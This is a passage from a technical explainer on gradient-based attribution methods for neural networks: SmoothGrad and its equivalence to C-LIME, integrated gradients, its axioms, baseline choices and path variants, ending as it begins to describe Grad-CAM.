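where each ε_i is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to every colour value independently. The user chooses σ and the number of samples n. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, which is a standard deviation of about 25 to 51 on a scale from 0 to 255. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. The method therefore costs about 50 times as much as a plain gradient, and it needs no change to the network.

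The evidence in the original paper is visual. No one knew which pixels the maps should highlight, so the researchers judged whether the highlights lay on the object and whether the maps for two objects in one photograph differed. In the same 200 images they used to judge guided backpropagation, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background. Training the network on noisy images also made the maps cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest ones.

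A clean map can still be wrong about the network. Smilkov and colleagues admit that pixels scattered across the image might be central to the decision, and that adding noise to the input might sharpen maps for other reasons, such as affecting different textures differently. The question is still open. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad to clean up its own maps but calls it uncertain whether the visual noise being removed reflects real features of the model. Choosing σ by eye also favours settings that produce the picture people expect.

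### A regression on noisy copies

The link to regression comes through LIME, a method that uses no derivatives. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to fit a small linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one input. LIME first describes the input as a list of parts that are present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels. It then switches off random parts and runs the classifier on each altered version. Finally, it fits a linear model to the outputs, using no more than a fixed number of parts and giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. The coefficients of this model serve as the explanation.

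In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a simpler version for continuous features, C-LIME. It adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of switching parts off, and fits an ordinary least-squares line to the network's outputs, with no weighting and no limit on the number of features. They proved that, with unlimited samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same answer:

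SmoothGrad(x) = C-LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹·cov(a, f(a))

Here a is a noisy copy of x, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and cov(a, f(a)) is the vector of covariances between each feature and the output. The noise is usually independent across features with variance σ², so each coefficient is cov(a_i, f(a))/σ², the slope from regressing the output on that feature alone.

The proof has two halves. For C-LIME, one sets the derivatives of the squared error to zero and solves for the slopes, as in any regression. For SmoothGrad, one uses Stein's lemma, a property of the normal distribution:

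cov(a, f(a)) = Σ·E[∇f(a)]

where E stands for the average over the noise. With a single feature, this is integration by parts. The normal density p, centred on x, satisfies p′(a) = −(a − x)·p(a)/σ², so

E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(a)·p(a) da = −∫ f(a)·p′(a) da = (1/σ²) ∫ (a − x)·f(a)·p(a) da

and the last expression is cov(a, f(a))/σ². The step requires a function without jumps. The scores of a ReLU network have bends but no jumps, so the result applies to them. It fails for a decision tree, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere although a line fitted to its outputs can have a slope.

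A gradient averaged over Gaussian noise can therefore be read literally as a set of regression coefficients. But the regression is on artificial data, in which the inputs are noisy copies of one image and the outcome is the network's score. The noise also makes the features uncorrelated, which real features seldom are. The theorem applies to C-LIME, whereas ordinary LIME estimates the effect of removing a patch, which is closer to a contribution than to a sensitivity. Other researchers have since extended the link to a common framework for eight explanation methods.

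*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the average of the gradients equals the gradient of a smoothed network, f̃(x) = E[f(x + ε)], whose output is the original network's output averaged over the noise. In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024), Zhou, Ma and colleagues use this equivalence to derive alternatives to Gaussian noise. They show that the shape and width of the noise determine the value the average converges to, while more samples only bring the estimate closer to that value. They treat NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network's weights instead of the input, as the same kind of smoothing. In *SmoothHess*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues apply Stein's lemma to second derivatives, which show how features interact. These derivatives are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network but can be nonzero in the smoothed network.

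### The noise level chooses the question

In the running example, F(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + 0.5·x2, the derivative with respect to x1 is 1 when x1 is below 1 and 0 when it is above. SmoothGrad averages these 1s and 0s over noisy copies of the input, so its coefficient for x1 at (2, 1) is the probability that a noisy x1 falls below 1. The coefficient for x2 is always 0.5.

| Standard deviation of the noise | x1 | x2 |
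|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.460 | 0.5 |

Each row correctly describes the effect of x1 at a different scale. With no noise, the coefficient measures the effect of a tiny change in x1, which is zero. With more noise, the regression covers more of the sloping part of the function, so the coefficient describes a broader trend. It approaches 0.5 for very large noise, because half the samples then fall on each side of the bend. This limit equals the average slope between the baseline and the input only because x1 is 2. At x1 = 3, the average slope from zero is one third, but SmoothGrad still approaches 0.5.

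SmoothGrad therefore helps with saturation only when the noise is large enough to produce samples outside the flat part. Even then, it has no baseline, and its values need not add up to any particular total. With σ = 1, multiplying the coefficients by the inputs gives about 0.32 + 0.5 = 0.82, much less than the 1.5 that the two features contributed. The fitted line may also be a poor summary of F. At the same noise level, it accounts for only 37% of the variation in the part of F that depends on x1, and the coefficient doesn't indicate how well the line fits.

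The noise level can also change the ranking. If the weight of x2 were 0.1 instead of 0.5, x2 would rank first at a noise level of 0.5, and x1 would rank first at a noise level of 1.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analyse the effect in terms of frequencies. Differentiation multiplies the size of a ripple sin(kx) by k, so fast ripples dominate the gradient even if they barely affect the output. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the ripple by exp(−σ²k²/2), which shrinks the fastest ripples most. In the function with the small ripple, noise with σ = 0.001 reduces the swing of the derivative from 10 to about 6. Noise with σ = 0.005 reduces it to less than 0.0001 and leaves the slope of 1. Together, differentiation and averaging act as a band-pass filter that emphasises ripples with k near 1/σ and suppresses slower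 and faster ones.

Maps made with different noise levels show different aspects of the same network. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the attributions of one variant, which averages squared gradients, can contradict each other as σ changes. They propose choosing the σ whose filter best matches the frequencies present in the network, so that users aren't tempted to adjust σ until the map looks right. But they acknowledge that this rule selects the σ that extracts the most information, whether or not a person would consider that information relevant. Their alternative, SpectralLens, combines maps from several noise levels. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) adds that the plain gradient, though grainy, reflects the network at every frequency because no averaging has filtered anything out.

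### Stability and the number of samples

Averaging makes attributions more stable. In the running example, moving x1 from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the plain gradient from 1 to 0, while SmoothGrad's coefficient, with σ = 1, only changes from 0.504 to 0.496. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when the input moves by some distance, SmoothGrad's output moves by at most that distance times a constant proportional to G/σ, where G is the gradient's largest possible size. (They print the constant as G/(2σ), which is too small because for f(x) = |x|, G is 1 but SmoothGrad changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at x = 0.) The bound does not depend on the number of features. More noise makes attributions more stable, but it does so by fitting the regression to points further from the input.

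In practice, SmoothGrad averages a limited number of samples, which adds its own error. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, the number of samples needed grows with (G/e)², where e is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites the same rate from separate work. The number of samples SmoothGrad needs depends only on the logarithm of the number of features, while the number C-LIME needs grows at least in proportion to the number of features.

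For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, one backward pass gives SmoothGrad a derivative for each value, while one run of the network gives C-LIME a single output. Fifty noisy copies therefore give C-LIME only fifty outputs, which cannot determine 150,528 slopes and an intercept. SmoothGrad in effect runs this regression with less computation than fitting it directly, which would be impractical.

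Agarwal and colleagues tested SmoothGrad and C-LIME on small networks trained on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. The two methods agreed closely after about 100 samples, far fewer than the bounds require. SmoothGrad was also more stable than C-LIME for a given number of samples. None of the data sets had more than 15 features, so the results provide little evidence about images.

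Fifty samples can be too few even in the running example. With σ = 0.5, the correct coefficient for x1 is 0.023, but in nearly a third of runs none of the 50 noisy values falls below 1, so the estimate is exactly zero. A map can therefore look stable after 50 samples and still miss slopes that noisy copies rarely reach.

Recent methods try to avoid sampling. In the running example, the coefficient is the probability that a ReLU is on, which one can look up in a table of the normal distribution. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, break the expected derivatives down across the network and smooth only the nonlinear functions that cause the shattering. Their method, SmoothDiff, is more than 100 times faster than SmoothGrad. The method in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the on-off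 switching of units with a softer rule that has an explicit formula, and it can also be combined with SmoothGrad.

### Noise outside the valid range

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, but adding Gaussian noise can push them outside that range. Half the noisy copies of a pure white pixel are brighter than white. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (2024), Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images, with 50 samples and noise of 20% of the range. On average, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the range, and every image had some. They consider gradients at such inputs meaningless and think they cause the speckle that remains no matter how many samples are averaged.

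Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level:

σ_i = (distance from x_i to the nearer end of the range) / z

The number z depends on how strictly the user wants to keep the noisy values within the range. At the recommended setting, z is about 2.24, so no more than 2.5% of a pixel's noisy values fall outside. On a scale from 0 to 255, a black pixel gets no noise, a pixel with a value of 25 gets noise of about 11, and a mid-grey pixel gets about 57.

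Zhou and colleagues report that AdaptGrad produces cleaner maps and higher sparseness, a measure of how concentrated the attributions are. On the image classifier VGG16, sparseness was 0.542 for the plain gradient, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad. They acknowledge that such measures test an explanation only indirectly, since a concentrated map can still highlight the wrong pixels. AdaptGrad also uses less noise than SmoothGrad. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, its noise averages about 11% of the range instead of 20%, so some of the difference may come from the smaller amount of noise rather than from adjusting the noise to each pixel.

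AdaptGrad also changes what the coefficients mean, because the slope for a mid-grey pixel describes a wide range of brightness and the slope for a nearly black one describes a narrow range. The regression theorem still applies to pixels that receive some noise, since it allows a different noise level for each feature. A pixel that is exactly black receives no noise, so its value never varies and it has no regression slope. AdaptGrad still gives it a number, the derivative averaged over noise in the other pixels.

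### Absolute values, squares and variances

The regression theorem holds only for the average of the signed derivatives. Many implementations take absolute values first, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the result is no longer the gradient of a smoothed model. For example, the derivative of f(x) = |x| is −1 to the left of x = 0 and 1 to the right. At x = 0, the signed average is 0, which is the slope of the best-fitting line, but the average absolute value is 1.

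*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes two further variants. SquareGrad averages the squares of the derivatives, and VarGrad takes their variance. At (2, 1) in the running example, with σ = 1, the results are:

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.159 | 0.5 |
| SquareGrad | 0.159 | 0.25 |
| VarGrad | 0.133 | 0 |

Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer averaging squared gradients because positive and negative slopes cannot cancel. Both this variant and VarGrad did much better than ordinary SmoothGrad in tests that remove the highest-ranked pixels and retrain the network, but neither gives regression coefficients. VarGrad measures how much a feature's slope changes within the neighbourhood, so it gives every feature a value of zero in a perfectly linear model, where coefficients are easiest to interpret.

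## What does integrated gradients gain by starting from a baseline?

SmoothGrad averages gradients around the input, while integrated gradients averages them along the straight line from a baseline to the input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by that feature's change from the baseline. The attributions add up exactly to the change in the model's output between the baseline and the input, even when the gradient at the input is zero. However, the user has to choose the baseline, and a different choice can change the attributions completely.

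### Averaging along a line

For an input x and a baseline x′, integrated gradients gives feature i the attribution

IG_i = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xi dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, the line passes through the darkened images in which the fireboat's score rose, so the average includes gradients from the steep part of the curve, which the gradient at the input does not reflect.

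A computer replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps, compute the gradient at the end of each step and average the results:

IG_i ≈ (xi − x′i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂F/∂xi, with the derivative taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, ..., m

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that approximating the integral with 20 to 300 steps usually gave a result within 5% of its true value. The paper used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, whose output is highly nonlinear.

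In the running example, F(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + 0.5·x2, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α). The derivative with respect to x1 is 1 until α reaches 0.5, where x1 passes the bend, and 0 after that. The derivative with respect to x2 is always 0.5.

| Feature | Average gradient | Change in the feature | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

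The attributions add up to 1.5 and match the contributions worked out by hand. Summing the gradients over too few steps misses part of this total. With 5 steps, two of the five gradients for x1 are 1 and the rest are 0, so x1 gets 0.8. With 15 steps, x1 gets 0.93.

### An average coefficient times a change

In a linear model, integrated gradients gives the usual contribution, βi(xi − x′i). In a nonlinear model, the average gradient replaces the coefficient. For a function of one feature, this average is the slope of the line through the two endpoints of the graph, which can differ from the slope of the line that best fits the points in between. In the running example, if x1 goes from 0 to 4, the average gradient is 0.25, and multiplying it by 4 gives the correct contribution of 1. A least-squares line fitted to evenly spread points between 0 and 4 has a slope of about 0.156, which would give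 0.625.

Integrated gradients also differs from regression when there are several features. Each partial derivative holds the other features fixed, but all the features change together along the line from the baseline to the input. For the product G = x1·x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the derivative with respect to x1 equals x2, so it rises from 0 to 1 along the line and averages 0.5. This average is halfway between the effect of x1 when x2 is absent and its effect when x2 is fully present.

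Integrated gradients can separate the effects of the two features because backpropagation gives a derivative for each one at every point on the line. The features are perfectly correlated along the line, so a regression on the outputs there could not separate them.

### Why the attributions add up

The property that attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′) is completeness, and for integrated gradients it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write the output along the line as a function of α alone:

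g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

By the chain rule, its slope is the sum of the effects of all the features:

g′(α) = Σ_i (xi − x′i) · ∂F/∂xi

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the result that the attributions sum to g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness also lets users check the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with the change in output, and to increase the number of steps if they differ. In the running example with 5 steps, the sum is 1.3 instead of 1.5.

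The proof needs the derivatives to exist at almost every point of the line. ReLU networks usually meet this condition, since a line normally crosses the bends at isolated points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives an exception. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the function max(x1, x2) has a bend at every point, so integrated gradients is undefined. Software still returns an answer, but one that depends on how the function is written. If the software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, it gives all the credit to x2 when the function is written as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, and all of it to x1 when the function is written as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1.

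When the baseline's score is close to zero, one can read the attributions as shares of the score itself. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. The attributions also revealed a flaw in a related network, where several atoms received identical values despite having different neighbours. The researchers traced this to an architecture that did not fully combine information about atoms and pairs.

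However, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. In the running example, assigning 1.5 to x2 and nothing to x1 would also satisfy completeness, so the split needs another justification.

### Axioms from cost sharing

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the split with axioms, properties that they think any attribution method should have. Besides completeness and implementation invariance, they use four:

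- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Sensitivity (b), or dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

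The plain gradient violates sensitivity (a) because of saturation. Integrated gradients satisfies it because features that match the baseline get zero attribution, so when only one feature differs, that feature gets the whole difference in the model's output.

The axioms come from economics. Suppose several towns share a water system, and F is the cost of meeting their demands. In the Aumann–Shapley method, published in 1974, all the demands grow together from zero to their final size, and each town pays its demand times the average marginal cost along the way. This is the formula for integrated gradients, with demands as features and zero demand as the baseline.

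### Other routes and Shapley values

One can integrate the gradient along any path from the baseline to the input, and every such path method is complete by the same proof. How the credit is divided among the features depends on the path whenever features interact. For the product G, changing x1 before x2 gives all the credit to x2, because the output stays at zero until x2 changes. The opposite order gives all the credit to x1, and the straight line gives each feature 0.5.

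In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths could also satisfy all the axioms. The Shapley value is such an average. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is switched from its baseline value to its input value, averaged over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time.

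Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree, for example on the function min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x2 is always three times x1, so the minimum is always x1 and integrated gradients gives x1 the whole change of 1. The Shapley value switches the features one at a time and averages over both orders. The first switch leaves the minimum at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each feature gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Crediting x1 suits the question of which feature held the output down as both grew, while an equal split suits the question of which features had to be present, since both were equally necessary.

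For x1^100·x2, with both features going from 0 to 2, the Shapley value splits the output equally between them, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to x1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* finds the second result more equitable because x1 enters the product 100 times. But returning either feature to 0 would still reduce the output to zero.

Integrated gradients takes less computation than switching features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. An image with 10,000 features has 10,000! possible orders for switching them, and even one sampled order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Switching features one at a time also produces mixtures of photograph and baseline that may not resemble anything in the training data.

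Integrated gradients can be less stable, though. For the minimum, an input of (0.99, 1) gives x1 all the credit, and an input of (1.01, 1) gives it all to x2. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that attributions can change this abruptly in networks with ReLU or max functions. It also proves that if the network's gradient changes smoothly enough, the attributions do too, and bounds how fast they can change.

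### What the uniqueness proofs cover

Lundstrom and colleagues also showed that the first uniqueness claim is false for neural networks. The claim relied on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing, which assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that no one pays a negative share. A classifier's score can fall when a feature's value increases, and attributions can be negative, so the theorem does not apply.

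Without these assumptions, the axioms also allow routes that double back. For the product G, one such route goes once around the square, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), and then to (1, 1) through (1, 0). The attributions are −1 for x1 and 2 for x2. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method satisfies the other three axioms. But a negative attribution for x1 makes little sense, because raising x1 never lowers the product within the square.

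Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature gets a negative attribution if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. For smooth functions, the only methods that satisfy all the axioms are averages over paths on which each feature moves only towards its input value. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to networks with ReLU and max functions, with some conditions on where the paths meet points at which the network isn't differentiable.

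The symmetry claim also had a gap. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the axiom applies only when the two features have equal input values and equal baseline values, so a method can satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* (2023) closed the gap with another axiom, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must then have the same shape for every input and baseline, so it cannot be straight only in the special cases. Contributions in a linear regression don't depend on units either, because rescaling a feature rescales its coefficient inversely.

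The same paper proves several further characterisations. The one closest to regression uses an axiom called symmetric monotonicity, which compares attributions per unit of change, A_i/(xi − x′i). For integrated gradients, this quantity is the average gradient. If one function's derivative with respect to xi does not exceed another function's derivative with respect to xj anywhere between the baseline and the input, the axiom requires the attribution per unit for xi to be no greater than the one for xj. For smooth functions, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b).

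Integrated gradients is unique only relative to a list of axioms, and those axioms take the baseline as given. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think there is probably no single best attribution method, since no cost-sharing method has every desirable property.

### The baseline determines the coefficient

Someone who reads a linear regression can change the reference value without changing the coefficients. With integrated gradients, the baseline determines which gradients enter the average, so the average coefficient changes too. In the running example, with the input at x1 = 2, different baseline values for x1 give:

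| Baseline for x1 | Average gradient | Change in x1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each attribution is correct for its own comparison. Moving x1 from 1 to 2 does not change the output, and moving it from −2 to 2 raises the output by 3. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because it specifies which comparison the attributions describe. But the user then needs a reason for choosing that comparison.

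Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. For images, they suggest a black image. A low score alone is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant", and attributions that use the altered photograph as a baseline would reflect the tampering. For text, they replace the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, with vectors of zeros. No word has such a vector, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

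Like gradient times input, integrated gradients with a black baseline can never give credit to black pixels, because xi − x′i is zero for each of them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows a map for a photograph of a killer whale that leaves out the black parts of the animal. A white baseline would have the same problem with white pixels. The paper also describes a hypothetical medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's recorded level is 0, a baseline of zeros gives blood sugar no importance, although that level would be fatal.

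### When zero changes its meaning

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested what happens when only the pixel encoding changes. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with black encoded as 0 and white as 1. They then built a second network for images with black encoded as −1 and white as 0. They kept the same weights and adjusted the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift. Both networks give the same output and have the same gradients for every digit, and both are 98.3% accurate.

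A method that explains how a network treats an image should therefore give the same map for both networks. The plain gradient did, but gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients gave different maps with a baseline of zeros, because zero means black to the first network and white to the second. It gave the same map when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both encodings.

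Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the pixels by different amounts, in the pattern of a checkered box. Every baseline they tried for integrated gradients now failed, and the box appeared in the maps. The rule for choosing the baseline caused the failure, because an image filled with the lowest pixel value no longer represents black everywhere. If the user shifts the baseline by the same pattern as the input, the differences xi − x′i stay the same, the line from baseline to input runs through equivalent images, and the attributions do not change. But the user has to know about the shift, and preprocessing steps are easy to overlook in data that no one can inspect by eye.

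### Averaging over many baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives to a black image. The valid image furthest from the input differs from it at every pixel, but contains a lot of information about it. A blurred copy of the input looks more like missing information, but it gives more credit to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise has neither fault, but some input pixels will match it by chance and get no credit.

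Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, avoids these chance matches by averaging over many baselines drawn from a distribution D:

EG_i = E[(xi − x′i) · ∂F/∂xi], with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

The average runs over baselines x′ from D and over values of α between 0 and 1. In practice, each sample uses one random baseline and one random point on the line from that baseline to the input, so a single loop estimates both averages. If the baselines are training images, black pixels in the input can receive credit, because most training images are not black in the same places.

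The attributions now add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. In the running example, suppose half the baselines are (0, 0) and half are (1, 0). Then x1 gets 0.5, the average of 1 and 0, and x2 gets 0.5. The total is 1, which is F(x) = 1.5 minus the average baseline output of 0.5. In a linear model with the training data as baselines, the attribution to xi is βi times xi minus its average, (xi − x̄i), as in a regression with centred features.

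The choice of baseline distribution still matters. If baselines are drawn from Gaussian noise centred on the input, xi − x′i averages zero, so every attribution in a linear model is zero, however large the coefficients are. Expected gradients also converges more slowly than integrated gradients because it samples both the baseline and the point along the path. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) says that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

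Sturmfels and colleagues tested the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by replacing the highest-ranked pixels and recording how far the class score fell. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers replaced pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline scores better when it resembles the test's method of removing pixels. They did not name a best baseline.

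Averaging over baselines can also bring back the saturation problem that integrated gradients was meant to solve. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) samples baselines from the line between the original baseline and the input. This gives a single integral that weights the gradient at position α by the probability that the sampled baseline lies before α. Gradients near the input therefore get the most weight, and these are the most affected by saturation. With baselines spread evenly along the line, x1 and x2 in the running example both get 0.25.

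### The points along the way

The straight line can pass through inputs unlike any real data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that on a line from a zero baseline, the early gradients may come from a region where no training data constrained the network. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* makes a similar point about models of physical systems, where the average state may never occur and a line between two possible states can cross impossible ones. Completeness still holds, so gradients from such points count as much as any others.

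*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) examines how this produces speckled maps. In one of its examples, the output hardly changed between α = 0.3 and α = 1, but the gradients there were still large. The contributions of all the pixels over that range must nearly cancel, since they sum to the change in output. But a single pixel's contributions may not cancel from step to step, because gradients at successive points tend to be similar, so pixels with no bearing on the class can build up sizeable attributions of either sign.

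Their method, Guided Integrated Gradients, chooses a route that avoids large gradients:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the input image, select the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and credit each with its derivative times its movement.
4. Repeat until the image is complete.

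The route can stray far from the straight line, so a second version fixes a number of anchors on the line that the route has to pass through. Kapishnikov and colleagues scored the methods by whether their highest-ranked pixels lay inside regions that people had marked. A score of 1 means that every pixel inside ranks above every pixel outside, and 0.5 is chance. With a black baseline, the results were:

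| Images | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided, no anchors | Guided, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (Inception network) | 0.634 | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| Open Images | 0.505 | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Retina scans | 0.801 | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

The gains on photographs are moderate, and on the retina scans the version without anchors did much worse than ordinary integrated gradients. The score measures agreement with people rather than with the network. On Open Images, a simple edge detector that does not use the network scored 0.606, higher than integrated gradients. The anchored version also improved on integrated gradients in a second test, which measured how well a network recognised images that showed only the highlighted regions.

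Letting the route depend on the network has a theoretical drawback, because it breaks linearity. Suppose we add 10·x1 to the product G, with the same baseline of (0, 0) and input of (1, 1). The derivative for x1 is now large, so x2 moves first. The product stays at zero during that move, and x1 gets all 11 units. If we add 10·x2 instead, x2 gets all 11. An unrelated term has switched the credit for the product from one feature to the other. Integrated gradients gives each feature half of the product in both cases. Its attributions add up in the same way as the coefficients of linear models, since the coefficients of a sum of two models are the sums of their coefficients.

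Other methods choose a path that stays closer to realistic inputs or that takes the network's responses into account. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses a generative model, a network trained to produce images, and follows a curved path through the images that model can generate. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) follow the shortest path, with distance measured by how strongly the network responds.

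### From coarse to fine

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) chooses a path from the image alone. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. In photographs, the strong patterns tend to be large shapes and the weak ones fine texture and noise. The straight-line path adds all the patterns at the same rate, while the spectral path starts with the strongest. At the recommended setting, the strongest pattern enters between α = 0 and α = 0.4, a pattern half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between 0.6 and 1.

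To test the method, they restored pixels in order of attribution, removed them in the same order, and subtracted one area under the confidence curve from the other. On ImageNet, the spectral route scored 0.342, 0.374 and 0.378 on three networks, compared with 0.159, 0.240 and 0.192 for integrated gradients. Guided Integrated Gradients scored between 0.251 and 0.303. The spectral route took about 16% more time than the straight line, and a route that gradually removes blur scored higher with one network on a set of pet photographs.

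Kim and colleagues prove that taking the strongest patterns first gives the closest approximation to the image for a given number of patterns. They leave open whether this makes the attributions more faithful, which is an empirical question. In a small trial on text, the ordering gave no advantage over the straight-line path.

The method still satisfies linearity because the path doesn't depend on the network. But a pixel's value can rise and then fall along the path. Suppose the difference from a black baseline is a grid of four pixels, with 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The strongest pattern brightens the black corner to about 0.4 before later patterns darken it again. A pixel that is black in both the image and the baseline can therefore receive credit, and the method may violate non-decreasing positivity.

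### Changing the weights instead of the route

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight line. At each step they take the change in the output and divide it among the features with weights

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

where g_i is the derivative for feature i. A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small one concentrates them on the features with the largest derivatives. The weights add up to 1, so the attributions are still complete. The researchers recommend τ = 3 for image networks.

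They report that, compared with those from the next-best method, the maps were on average about 47 times as stable under small changes to the input and matched the outlines of objects about 24% better. In tests that add or remove pixels in order of importance, the average lead on ImageNet was only 0.44%. The gain in stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map that gave every pixel the same value would be even more stable.

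The weights also don't behave like coefficients, because a feature with a derivative of zero still has exp(0) = 1 in the numerator and so always gets a share. If we add a third feature with no effect on F to the running example and use τ = 3, that feature receives 0.44 of the total of 1.5. The amount depends on τ, which Myana and colleagues tuned for image networks, but the weights violate sensitivity (b) for any positive τ.

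## What does Grad-CAM take gradients of?

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) differentiates the class score with respect to the feature maps of a late convolutional layer rather than the pixels. A feature map is the grid of activations that one filter produces for an image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its units tend to respond to meaningful parts of objects and still correspond to positions in the image. Only a few layers lie between these feature maps and the score, so a linear description of the score spans fewer layers than one that starts from the pixels.

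### From feature maps to a heatmap

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG-16 produces 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 positions. Grad-CAM turns them into a heatmap in four steps:

1. Backpropagate the score of class c to this layer, which gives one derivative for each position in each map.
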